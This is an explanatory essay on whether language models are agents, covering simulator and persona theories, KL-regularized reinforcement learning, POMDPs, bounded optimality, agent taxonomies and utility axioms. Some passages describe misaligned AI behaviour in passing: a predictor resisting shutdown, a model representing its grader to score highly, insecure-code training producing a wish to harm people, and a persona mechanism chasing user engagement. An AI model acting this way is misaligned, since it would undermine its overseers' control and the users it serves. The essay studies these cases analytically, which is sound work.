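*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer who publishes as janus, argues against the idea that a pretrained model is an agent whose only goal is to predict text. Such an agent should want text that is easier to predict. Given the chance, it would write repetitive passages, or resist anyone who tried to shut it down before it had finished predicting. But pretraining never samples the model's output and scores what happens next, so janus sees no reason to expect the model to have preferences about the consequences of its output. This argument is about what training rewards, and it doesn't rule out such preferences arising by accident.

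The claim that the training text is fixed should be limited to a single training run, because a model's outputs can change the text that later models are trained on. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation from ChatGPT and repeat it in papers and blogs, which end up in the next model's training data. If the next model contains the same computation, training reinforces that computation because it now predicts the data well. Training could therefore select computations that lower the loss by changing the world, and according to the essay, this doesn't require the model to want anything. The loop is slow and indirect, since it depends on what people choose to copy and closes only at the next training run.

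### Models that imitate agents

A language model can copy frequencies across writers and still be consistent within one text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of statements, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements by a single writer. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels and then sampled new ones from it. Of these, 31% fitted an A writer, 33% fitted a B writer, and 36% fitted only a writer who believed everything.

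The network had evidently learned to infer who was writing. Five tokens into an article, Andreas could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy, which is about as high as possible. If each token is a statement and the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, one in sixteen of the authors who believe everything will by chance draw all five statements from the same set, so even an ideal reader would be right only 97.9% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, the network wrote like an A author 89% of the time.

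Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, because its apparent beliefs change from one sample to the next, but that it can easily be made to act like one. He finds similar behaviour in networks trained on real text. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained one on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. By setting this unit's value, they could control the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

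*Simulators* calls the pretrained model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. A model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goal, pursued well or badly, up to the limit of its own ability. In a story about a detective and a thief, it has to predict both of them. Janus grants that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, as the construction with *M_f* shows, but argues that a utility function is a poor summary of the model's behaviour. People in the training text have conflicting goals and often pursue them badly, and many tokens, such as the year in a date, aren't anybody's attempt to achieve something.

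*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates the same view with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it. If the person gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies. But if the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. The chatbot never settled on an object, and Shanahan and colleagues think it likewise never settles on one character. They note that this is easy to fix, for instance by having the model write the object in a hidden note. A coding agent does much the same when it writes out a plan before it starts.

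Shanahan and colleagues say that the simulator has no agency or goals of its own, although a character can appear to have both. They also concede that once the model can send email or use other tools, the difference between acting for oneself and role-playing someone who does begins to look "a little moot". Deleting a folder, for example, has the same effect in both cases. The difference also doesn't affect whether the system is an agent in Russell and Norvig's undemanding sense, which Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. It does matter for predicting behavior, because a character's goal may disappear when the text around the character changes, whereas the model's own goal should remain.

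### Personas after post-training

These accounts mainly describe models that have had only pretraining, but commercial coding agents are also post-trained. More recent work examines whether the view still holds after post-training, usually in terms of personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across documents from one speaker. A person who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the writing. The paper treats the idea that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas as a hypothesis.

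*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training mostly selects and refines one persona, called the Assistant. Its best evidence comes from surprising side effects of training. A model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests may start to express a wish to harm people, but a model trained on requests that explicitly ask for insecure code doesn't. On the persona account, the model generalizes from the kind of author its training data suggests, which is malicious if the flaws were slipped in and obliging if they were requested.

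Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training a model further on stories about human characters changes the Assistant's traits, although the stories provide no direct evidence about the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looks for persona vectors, directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits. Adding vectors from early in pretraining to the finished model's activity still changed its behaviour. The paper concludes that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. The experiment supports the claim that structures from pretraining survive and still affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that post-training added nothing else. Marks and colleagues themselves warn that the parts a model keeps from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret,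 which would make reuse look more complete than it is.

One result from Marks and colleagues is hard to explain if the model is a pure simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, the user would ask a simple question about dice, and on tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Copying the frequency of heads would not produce this result. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model behind it typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, as a predictor of fair coins should. After post-training, the Assistant's preferences affected predictions of events that had nothing to do with the Assistant's own words. Marks and colleagues don't think that such observations settle where a system's agency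 comes from.

Marks and colleagues also point out that agency doesn't have to come from personas. Networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without human games to imitate. They expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't come from a persona, though they had not noticed the persona account becoming less accurate during 2025.

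### What a reward adds

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, a grader gives each output *y* a reward *R(y)*, and training looks for a policy *π* that maximizes

E[*R(y)*] – *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π₀*)

Here *π₀* is the original model and *β* is a number that the developer chooses. The penalty discourages the new policy from straying far from the old one. The best policy has a simple form:

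*π\*(y)* = *π₀(y)* exp(*R(y)*/*β*) / *Z*

The formula multiplies each output's old probability by exp(*R*/*β*), then divides by *Z* so that the results add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the formula turns the objective into *β* ln *Z* – *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π\**). Only the second term depends on *π*, and since a divergence can't be negative, the objective is largest when *π* equals *π\**.

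Suppose the original model produces one output with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the grader scores the common output 0 and the rare one 1. With *β* = 0.5, the rare output's weight becomes 0.1 × e² = 0.739, while the common one's stays at 0.9. The rare output's new probability is 0.739/(0.739 + 0.9), or about 0.45. With *β* = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the rare output's probability rises above 0.999.

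At *β* = 0.5 the best policy still produces the worthless output more than half the time. The reason becomes clear when we compare three policies:

| Probability of the rewarded output | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the original model) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 | –0.15 |

An agent that maximized only reward would pick the last row. The rule that an agent should randomize only between equally good actions doesn't apply to the regularized objective, because the penalty depends on the policy's probabilities and can't be computed from the sampled output alone. A model that perfectly optimized this objective would therefore still fall short of the highest expected reward, by an amount its developer chose.

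*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The formula also resembles Bayes's rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar reading, in which training updates the model's guesses about who is speaking, but they think the experiments don't fully support its strict form.

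Reinforcement learning preserves some of the relative frequencies the model learned earlier. It multiplies the probabilities of two outputs with the same reward by the same factor, so if one was twice as common as the other before, it should still be twice as common afterward. An output with a probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) accordingly describes the best policy as the original one tilted by the reward.

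The tilt also accounts for later consequences. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a version for single tokens, which multiplies each token's old probability by exp(*Q*/*β*). The value *Q* summarizes the rewards of all the ways the original model might continue after that token. Suppose a model answering arithmetic questions begins by working the problem out 20% of the time, and is then right 90% of the time. The other 80% of the time, it answers straight away and is right 30% of the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and *β* = 0.1, the formula raises the share of answers that begin with working from 20% to 43%, even though the opening words earn no reward themselves.

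That figure assumes that the model can also learn to answer correctly without working. If the network can't do the sum in one step, so that its accuracy after each kind of opening is fixed, the best share of answers with working is 99%. Limits on what a network can represent can thus push it much closer to always doing the same thing. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this problem for rewards of 0 and 1. If the ideal distribution is out of reach, then as *β* shrinks, any advantage in the share of correct outputs eventually outweighs closeness to the original model, and training may collapse onto a handful of correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to expected reward itself, which the penalty only counteracts.

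### Training over many steps

A coding agent acts several times before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. The standard mathematical description of this is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, such as the full contents of the developer's machine. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent sees only an observation, such as the output of a command, whose probability depends on the state. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy maps the history of observations and actions to a new action, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

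This description also implies that a summary of the history is good enough if it preserves the agent's belief state, which is the probability of each possible state given everything so far. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in auth.ts or in a database file. A test report names auth.ts 90% of the time if the bug is there and 30% of the time if it isn't. After a report that names auth.ts, the probability that the bug is there is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. A summary can omit the report without any loss if it keeps the 75%, but if it omits both, the agent is back at 50%.

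*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formalism to describe training on people's preferences between responses, which produced the early chatbots, as a single-step process and agentic reinforcement learning as a process with many steps.

| | Single-step training | Agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One prompt, fully visible | A changing world, partly visible |
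| Actions | Text | Text and tool calls |
| What follows an action | The episode ends | A new state, which may be uncertain |
| Reward | One score for the response | A score for finishing, possibly with smaller ones for progress |
| Objective | E[*r(a)*] | E[Σ *γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)*] |

The discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At *γ* = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts 37% as much as an immediate one. A user who only needs the repair by tomorrow does not prefer an earlier finish, so the training objective can differ from the task score even when both count the same finished repairs.

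Even a single response has many steps if every token counts as an action, but in agentic training the environment also responds before the agent has finished. The agent's actions therefore determine some of its later inputs, and training rewards actions that lead to useful inputs. For example, it can reward running tests because the agent can use the results. From the start, the objective includes an incentive to influence later inputs, which was absent in next-token training on fixed text.

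Zhang and colleagues say that agentic training enables a language model to act as an autonomous decision-maker. But their formalism describes only the problem that the developer sets, not the kind of solution the network finds.

### What the reward selects

In a simple algorithm called REINFORCE, the model makes several attempts at a task, and the software subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from each attempt's reward. Suppose two of four repairs pass and earn 1, and the other two fail and earn 0. With the average as the baseline, the passing attempts count +0.5 and the failing ones –0.5. The algorithm then changes the weights so that the tokens in the passing attempts become more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. The reward is a multiplier in this calculation and need not appear in the model's input. If both passing attempts happened to begin by opening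 the test file, the update will make the model more likely to do that again, whether or not it helped.

Over many tasks, useless habits should tend to average out, but different policies can still earn the same reward. One agent might aim for working code, another for passing tests, and a third might follow a large collection of good habits without aiming for anything. If working code and passing tests always coincided in training, all three would have earned the same scores, and we couldn't tell from the scores which one the developer had produced. To find out, researchers would have to construct or find situations in which the three would act differently. The algorithm also doesn't rule out a model that represents its grader and tries to score highly.

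Marks and colleagues offer a different example, in which a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The model might develop a simple mechanism that selects whichever persona is likely to hold a particular user's attention. The system as a whole would then behave as though it were pursuing engagement, even though no persona had that goal and talking to any of them would not reveal it. They suspect that a mechanism this simple might stop working in situations very different from training. In that case, "it maximizes engagement" would describe the assistant fairly well only in situations like those in training.

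### The best program for a given machine

One way to credit training with producing something rational, without claiming that the result has a goal inside, is to use the weaker standard of bounded optimality. A chess program that eventually finds the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose choosing among programs instead of actions. For a machine *M*, a set of environments **E** and a utility function, a bounded-optimal program is

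*l*ₒₚₜ = the program *l* that runs on *M* and makes *V(l, M,* **E***)* largest

where *V* is the expected utility of what happens when *M* runs *l*. Some program must be best among the finitely many that fit in a computer's memory, so the standard is always attainable, although finding that program may be extremely hard.

Their example is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose it can use one of three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter arrives after 6 seconds, the bounded-optimal program uses the 5-second rule. The 7-second rule makes better decisions, but they don't count because they come after the next letter arrives.

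Training a language model looks much like a search for such a program. The machine is the network's architecture together with the scaffold and its token limits, and the possible programs are the settings of the weights. The environments are the training tasks, and the utility is the reward. Agentic training without the KL penalty then has the same objective as Russell and Subramanian's definition, which is to find the program with the highest expected utility over the environments among those the machine can run. Pretraining also fits, with the logarithmic score as the utility. In their definition, the utility function is outside the agent, like the textbook's performance measure, and the agent need not represent it.

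Training is not guaranteed to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian prove that their constructions yield it, but training makes a long series of small adjustments and has no such proof. The KL penalty also changes the target. In the example with *β* = 0.5, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has an expected reward of 0.45, although 1 was available. And a program that is best for the training tasks may be far from best for a customer's tasks, or for the training tasks with a shorter context window.

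Evidence can count against the claim that a trained agent is close to bounded-optimal. If other weights for the same network score clearly higher on the same tasks within the same limits, the agent fell short. Without such a comparison, calling the agent the best program for its machine mostly restates what its developers were trying to build.

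## Where agent surveys place language models in the textbook taxonomy

Bounded optimality rates a program by its score on a given machine, regardless of what the program contains. Russell and Norvig's five designs classify programs by their contents: rules, a record of the world, goals, a utility function, or a component that learns. Writers on language-model agents disagree about which design these systems fit, and some reject the older frameworks altogether. Much of the disagreement arises because they look at different parts of the same system.

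*Exploring Large Language Model Based Intelligent Agents* (2024), a survey of definitions and methods, uses the five designs unchanged and classifies language-model agents as learning agents. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026), a benchmark study, more often classifies them as goal-based agents. Other writers classify agents differently. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats them as the latest stage in a history of agent technology, and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) calls them a third paradigm. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, describes them in reinforcement-learning terms. Abou Ali and Dornaika argue in *Agentic AI* (2025) that older frameworks misdescribe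 such systems, while Botti argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) that the older concept of an agent still covers them.

| Source | Date | What an agent is | Place given to language-model agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | September 2023 | An artificial entity that senses, decides and acts | The latest of several historical stages | A general-purpose model serves as the "brain" |
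| *Exploring Large Language Model Based Intelligent Agents* | January 2024 | Anything that can perceive its environment and act | Learning agents | They improve with experience |
| Botti | June 2025 | An autonomous entity that perceives and acts to achieve its goals | Ordinary intelligent agents | A language model can do the deciding in the older scheme |
| Abou Ali and Dornaika | October 2025 | A self-contained autonomous system built to accomplish a goal | A neural lineage, separate from the symbolic one | They work by stochastic generation and prompts |
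| Arunkumar and colleagues | January 2026 | A control system with observations, memory, tools and a policy | A third paradigm | A pretrained model replaces hand-written rules and task-specific training |
| de Santana and Cortiz | October 2026 | The textbook's definition: it perceives through sensors and acts through actuators | Often goal-based if no learning is involved; otherwise overlapping with learning agents | They plan toward an objective |
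| van Duijn and colleagues | October 2026 | A system that acts, observes the effects and adapts its policy | Reinforcement-learning agents that use a language model | Feedback can change what they do |

### Goal-based and learning at once

The repair of auth.ts fits both textbook categories these writers choose. De Santana and Cortiz define a goal-based agent as one that reasons explicitly about future states to choose a sequence of actions. The user's request gives the coding agent a goal, which it takes several steps to reach. *Exploring Large Language Model Based Intelligent Agents* defines learning agents by their ability to improve with experience. Training produced the weights the agent used to choose those steps, and the test report from step 1 improved the patch in step 3. The first classification depends on how the agent picks an action, and the second on how its behaviour improves.

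A designer can add the textbook's learning component to any of the other agent designs, so a goal-based agent that learns is still goal-based.

It is less obvious that a system with fixed weights learns at all. *Exploring Large Language Model Based Intelligent Agents* says that the language model in such an agent needs no further training. It describes the agent as having five parts: the model, an objective, a memory, a range of actions, and a "rethink" step in which the agent reflects on its last action and the resulting feedback. It lists Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, as untrained. But *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Voyager builds up a library of skills. Voyager could therefore improve with experience without any change to its weights.

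Training before release is a poor reason to call something a learning agent. A spam filter that a company trained last year and never updated would then qualify, although it no longer responds to experience. On the stricter reading, the coding agent learns only if something it keeps affects later jobs. Suppose it discovers that the login tests fail unless a database is running, saves a note, and the next morning reads the note and starts the database first. The agent has learned if the note counts as part of its program, but has only remembered, as a model-based agent can, if the note counts as part of its record of the world. The five designs do not settle which it is.

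The goal-based label also needs evidence, since the loop in Codex or Claude Code has no step that predicts the outcomes of actions. De Santana and Cortiz met a related difficulty in experiments that gave 300 web tasks to agents built from three models, three protocols and four software frameworks. In early trials they described each tool by what it did, and the agents ignored them all. Agents began to use the tools only after the descriptions took the form "Use this tool when you need to…". Even then, only agents built on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, visibly used any.

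The new descriptions read like condition–action rules, the mechanism of a simple reflex agent. An agent that compared the likely results of its actions should have been able to tell from the original descriptions when a tool would help. Clear instructions also help agents that plan, so the episode does not prove that these were reflex agents. The models were also much weaker than those in current commercial products. Still, all three models ran in the same frameworks, so the software around a model does not by itself make an agent goal-based.

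### Stages, paradigms and traditions

Xi and colleagues wrote their survey when language-model agents were new, and it is now mainly of historical interest. They start with symbolic agents, which reason by logical rules, and reactive agents, which respond quickly to what they sense. They then describe agents trained by reinforcement learning, agents that transfer knowledge between tasks, and language-model agents. They credit language-model agents with abilities from the earlier stages, such as planning comparable to that of symbolic agents.

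"The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents: A Survey" divides an agent into three parts, called perception, brain and action. For example, when a person asks whether it will rain, the perception module converts the question into a form the model can use. The brain reasons from the current weather and online weather reports, and the action module answers and hands over an umbrella. These parts closely resemble Russell and Norvig's sensors, agent program and actuators, but the survey doesn't specify which of their five agent designs the brain uses.

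The choice of design can change what an agent does. Suppose a person's utility falls by 2 points if they carry an umbrella and by 10 if they get wet. At a 30% chance of rain, going without an umbrella loses 3 points on average, so a utility-based agent hands one over. At 10% it loses only 1 point, so the agent doesn't. An agent whose only goal is to keep the person dry hands it over both times. But a simple reflex agent with the rule "hand over the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 20%" does exactly what the utility-based agent does. To tell these two apart, an observer has to change the penalties. If the person has heavy luggage and carrying an umbrella now loses 5 points, the utility-based agent hands it over only when the chance of rain is above 50%, while the reflex agent still does so above 20%.

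Arunkumar and colleagues sort agents into three paradigms by the source of their competence. Symbolic agents rely on hand-written rules, reinforcement-learning agents learn a policy for a specific task by trial and error, and language-model agents use a pretrained model as a general controller that can often handle new tasks without extra training. The second and third paradigms now overlap, because developers also use the agentic training that Zhang and colleagues describe. A coding agent trained with rewards, for example, belongs to both. Arunkumar and colleagues themselves list reinforcement learning from human feedback among the ways language-model agents improve.

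They also define a language-model agent mathematically, inside a POMDP. Their definition has five components: the states of the environment, the observations, the agent's memory, its tools and its policy. At each step, the agent receives an observation *O* and combines it with its previous memory, its last stretch of reasoning and the feedback from its last action to form a new memory *M*. It then samples some reasoning *Z* and an action *A*:

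*Z* ~ *P*(*Z* | *M*, *O*), and then *A* ~ *π*(*A* | *Z*, *M*)

This definition describes the repair of auth.ts well, but its five components do not include a reward function, which a POMDP normally has. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message, but no number that ranks one run above another. The definition therefore specifies how an agent operates but not what, if anything, it maximizes. An agent that printed the same word after every observation would satisfy it as well as a good programmer would. Adding the user's measure would make some solutions better than others.

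Van Duijn and colleagues define agents more strictly than Russell and Norvig, who count even a clock as one. They require a system to use feedback to adapt its policy, which excludes the clock and a vacuum cleaner with fixed rules. Their example of adaptation is a kitchen robot that has to chop an onion after the knife has moved, and should first fetch the knife from its new location. In the textbook scheme this takes no learning, since a model-based agent updates its record of where the knife is and a goal-based agent makes a new plan. A policy defined over all possible histories can already contain the right response to a moved knife, in which case the robot changes its actions without changing its policy. Van Duijn and colleagues accept that a general enough policy could cope in this way.

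They also distinguish three historic types of agent. Robotic assistants, such as welding robots and autopilots, do routine work for people. Belief-desire-intention agents, from cognitive science and logic, model human reasoning about what to do. Swarm agents are simple individuals that together produce complicated patterns, as in algorithms inspired by ant colonies. These types divide research by its purpose, so agents of the same type can have different designs among the five. An autopilot might plan a route toward a goal or follow fixed rules, and a swarm can consist entirely of simple reflex agents.

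### Belief-desire-intention agents

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning, and AI researchers adapted it in the 1990s. Botti explains its three parts. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true about the world, which may be wrong or incomplete. Desires are situations it would like to bring about, including some it will never pursue. Intentions are the desires it has committed to achieving.

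A BDI program repeats a cycle: it revises its beliefs using new percepts, generates options from its beliefs and current intentions, filters the options to decide which to adopt, and acts. It keeps each intention until it achieves it, finds it impossible, or replaces it with something more important, so it does not have to plan from scratch at every step.

The beliefs of a BDI agent repairing auth.ts would include "three tests fail". Its desires might be passing tests and tidier code, and its intention would be to fix the tests. The program would store each of these in an explicit data structure, so a programmer could open the list of intentions and delete one. The basic loop of a language-model agent has no such list. The model might write "I'll fix the tests first and tidy up later", and that sentence can influence later steps because it stays in the text, but no code checks those steps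 against it.

Beliefs differ in a similar way. Bădică and colleagues use the false statement that Costin Bădică, the paper's first author, is the new chief executive of Google. A classical knowledge-based system given this statement adds it to its store of facts and can revise related ones. A language model can use the statement for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same, so the next user's answers are unaffected. A scaffold with permanent memory could carry the statement over to later conversations, but the model might still rely on what it learned in training instead.

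### The charge of conceptual retrofitting

Abou Ali and Dornaika use the term "conceptual retrofitting" for describing language-model systems with frameworks made for symbolic programs, such as belief-desire-intention (BDI) and the perceive-plan-act-reflect loop. They argue that these frameworks imply a false continuity with systems that ran on explicit rules and planning algorithms, and obscure what happens when a model generates its next step stochastically from a prompt. They propose separate symbolic and neural lineages with "fundamentally incompatible" mechanisms.

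The charge is largely correct for BDI. A BDI program enforces commitment to an intention, but a language model will sometimes state an intention in its output and not keep to it. Whether the charge is correct for the loop depends on the scaffold. In Codex, perceiving and acting are steps in the program, while planning and reflecting are often only text that the model may or may not write. But van Duijn and colleagues describe scaffolds that call the model once to generate a step and again, with a different prompt, to evaluate it, so reflection is also a step in the program.

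Abou Ali and Dornaika's review of 90 publications does little to establish that the two lineages are incompatible. They found 165 records, which fell to 120 without duplicates and to 78 after they excluded 42 as irrelevant, and then added 12 older theoretical papers as background. They sorted the 78 core studies into the two lineages using a framework they had already drawn up, so the sorting could not test whether the framework was right. They admit that assigning a hybrid system to one lineage sometimes meant simplifying it. They also recommend combining the two approaches, so "incompatible" can only mean that one mechanism is a bad description of the other.

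Botti published his article four months earlier, so he was responding to the wider fashion for terms like "agentic AI", not to this particular charge. His diagram of an agent has a box with a question mark between perception and action, which a designer can fill with planning, pattern recognition or a language model. He cites an IBM example in which an "agentic AI" coordinates a house's thermostat, lights and appliances, and points out that researchers have long called this a multi-agent system. Botti agrees that language models add something important. A language model can break down a request that no programmer anticipated, whereas a hard-coded BDI agent has a fixed library of plans.

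Botti is right that the general concept of an agent still applies when the mechanism changes. His advice that developers should reuse decades of research on agents holds for only some results. Early experimenters saw language-model agents get stuck asking each other questions, and Botti suggests that work on coordination and game theory could explain such behaviour. That work concerns how agents respond to one another, so it may well apply however the agents work internally. But a BDI agent's intentions persist because of the code that manages them, and an agent without that code does not automatically have the same persistence.

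Developers can build a belief-desire-intention (BDI) structure into an agent. Bădică and colleagues describe NatBDI, in which the agent's beliefs are sentences derived from its percepts and its plans are instructions that developers write in a restricted form of natural language. A separate model judges whether the beliefs imply the condition attached to a plan. If no plan applies, a policy trained by reinforcement learning picks the action. In ChatBDI, a language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions within the BDI structure. Both systems show that a neural network can work inside a symbolic framework. Because their designers added that framework deliberately, they are not evidence that an ordinary coding agent has the same structure.

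Bădică and colleagues also report the opposite complaint from some researchers, that much of the work on groups of language-model agents uses the term "multi-agent system" for software that lacks real autonomy or social interaction. On this view, the older concepts are sound, but many of the new systems do not yet fit them.

These classifications don't affect the definition of a rational agent, which concerns only behaviour, whereas BDI and the perceive-plan-act-reflect loop describe programs. Suppose one company builds a BDI program with hand-written plans and another builds a language-model agent. On the same thousand repairs, both run the tests first, patch according to the report, and average 0.80 points. By the user's measure, they are equally rational on those repairs. The definition also allows for stochastic generation, since a policy can assign probabilities to actions.

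The charge does apply to the five designs, because they too describe programs. In Abou Ali and Dornaika's comparison of human and symbolic functions, the goal stack and the utility function together correspond to motivation. Someone makes the mistake they describe by concluding that a coding agent must contain a utility function because it makes sensible trade-offs. The reflex agent with the umbrella also made sensible trade-offs without a utility function, as long as the costs stayed the same.

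### Whether POMDPs belong to the symbolic lineage

Abou Ali and Dornaika also place POMDPs in the symbolic lineage, together with the simpler Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the full state of the world. They say that MDPs suit deterministic, rule-based domains and can't handle uncertainty robustly. But their definition of an MDP includes transition probabilities, which represent the uncertain results of actions. They put deep reinforcement learning in the neural lineage, although it is a method for finding good policies for problems usually stated as MDPs or POMDPs. Van Duijn and colleagues introduce reinforcement learning with such an environment, defined by a transition function and a reward function, and then put a language model in the role of the agent.

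This placement confuses a problem, the POMDP, with one way of solving it. In an earlier example, a test report raised the probability that a bug was in auth.ts from 50% to 75%. One program could calculate the 75% by Bayes's rule, store it and use it to look up the best action. Another could be a neural network that reads the report and opens auth.ts without storing a probability. Both programs are solving the same POMDP and can earn the same score.

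Abou Ali and Dornaika object that tracking beliefs takes too much computation to work at scale. This is a serious problem for the first program. If each of 30 files might contain a bug, exact tracking can involve 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. But the second program doesn't have to do this computation, which comes from the first program's method.

Abou Ali and Dornaika nearly make this point when they call MDPs and POMDPs a "theoretical language" that modern systems implement in entirely new ways. If that is right, Arunkumar and colleagues are not retrofitting when they define language-model agents with a POMDP. The definition does not imply that the model must keep a list of possible states and their probabilities.

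### One coding agent with its parts changed

The usefulness of the five designs is easiest to judge on a single agent. If the coding agent's weights stay fixed and its scaffold sends the model only the latest percept, nothing carries over between calls, since the model itself keeps nothing, as Perrier and Bennett stress. After the first test run, the model's input contains the three failures but no longer includes the request. After the agent opens the files, the input contains code but not the failures.

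This is a simple reflex agent. The label is useful because we can predict from it that the agent can't tell whether it has already tried a fix. But it doesn't tell us much about what happens within one step. If a single percept contains both the request and the test report, the model might compare several patches and predict the effect of each before choosing. It would then reason like a goal-based agent, even though it responds only to the current percept.

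Restoring the full transcript gives the agent a memory, but that alone doesn't make it model-based. If a colleague edits auth.ts after the agent has read it, the transcript still contains the old version. A model-based agent also uses information about how the world changes without its help, so it would treat the old contents as doubtful. A developer could test for this by telling the coding agent that a colleague is working on the same file and seeing whether it rereads the file before editing.

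The developer next adds a goal to the standing instructions, that the login tests must pass and no other part of the program may change. Whether this makes the agent goal-based depends on how the model uses the goal. Replacing the goal with "explain the failure but edit nothing" is a weak test, because the agent could pass it with a learned rule that links the word "explain" to not editing. Breaking the test runner is a better test. An agent that relies on habit may repeat the failing command, while one that works out what the command was for may find another way to check its patch. A learned rule could cover this case too, so the developer would need to try several unfamiliar obstacles.

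The fourth change adds an explicit scoring step. The scaffold prompts the model for two patches and an estimate of each one's chance of success, subtracts a penalty for the size of the change, and applies the patch with the higher score. Suppose a small patch has a true success rate of 0.80 and a penalty of 0.05, for a score of 0.75, while a rewrite has a true success rate of 0.90 and a penalty of 0.20, for a score of 0.70. With accurate estimates, the agent chooses the small patch. If the model instead estimates the rewrite's chance of success at 0.98, the rewrite scores 0.78 and the scaffold applies it.

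This agent is utility-based, but it has just lost 0.05 points, and a simpler agent that favored small patches would have done better. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that giving the same model different roles can amplify its flaws, and this agent uses one model both to write the patches and to estimate their quality.

In the final case, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights after each repair. This is the last of five styles of interaction that Van Duijn and colleagues describe. In the first three, the user writes a fixed prompt, which may be just a question or may include examples or steps of reasoning. In the fourth, software revises the prompt based on earlier answers, and in the fifth, the weights change as well. The first style involves no feedback, so a system that answers one question and stops would not meet their definition of an agent. For the textbook's learning category, the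 main division is between the fifth style, which clearly qualifies, and the fourth, which raises the same doubt as the note about the database.

Weight updates can be added to any version of the coding agent. The version without memory would become a better-trained reflex agent, but it still could not tell what it had already tried. The version with a transcript, a goal and a scoring step would be goal-based, utility-based and learning at the same time, and also model-based if it accounted for the colleague's changes. Because one agent can fit several of the five designs, they work better as a list of components to look for than as separate categories.

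A developer can read the scaffold's code to see whether it keeps a transcript, calculates a score or updates the weights. If the code leaves prediction and comparison to the model, the developer needs experiments to find out whether the model predicts outcomes and ranks them consistently.

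## Experiments on whether one utility function fits a model's choices

Researchers test whether a language model ranks outcomes consistently by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looking for one utility function that accounts for the answers. The standard of consistency comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. A utility function over a list of outcomes fixed in advance can fail to fit a model's choices, although some utility function will fit any behaviour if it can reward whole histories of actions.

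### The four axioms

The conditions, or axioms, concern lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is a lottery with a single entry. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, state the axioms for any three lotteries L, M and N, in substance as follows:

- Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
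- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same share of N does not change which of them the agent prefers.

An agent that satisfies all four has a utility function *u* such that it likes L at least as much as M exactly when the expected value of *u* is at least as high under L as under M. The zero point and unit of *u* are arbitrary, as they are for the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

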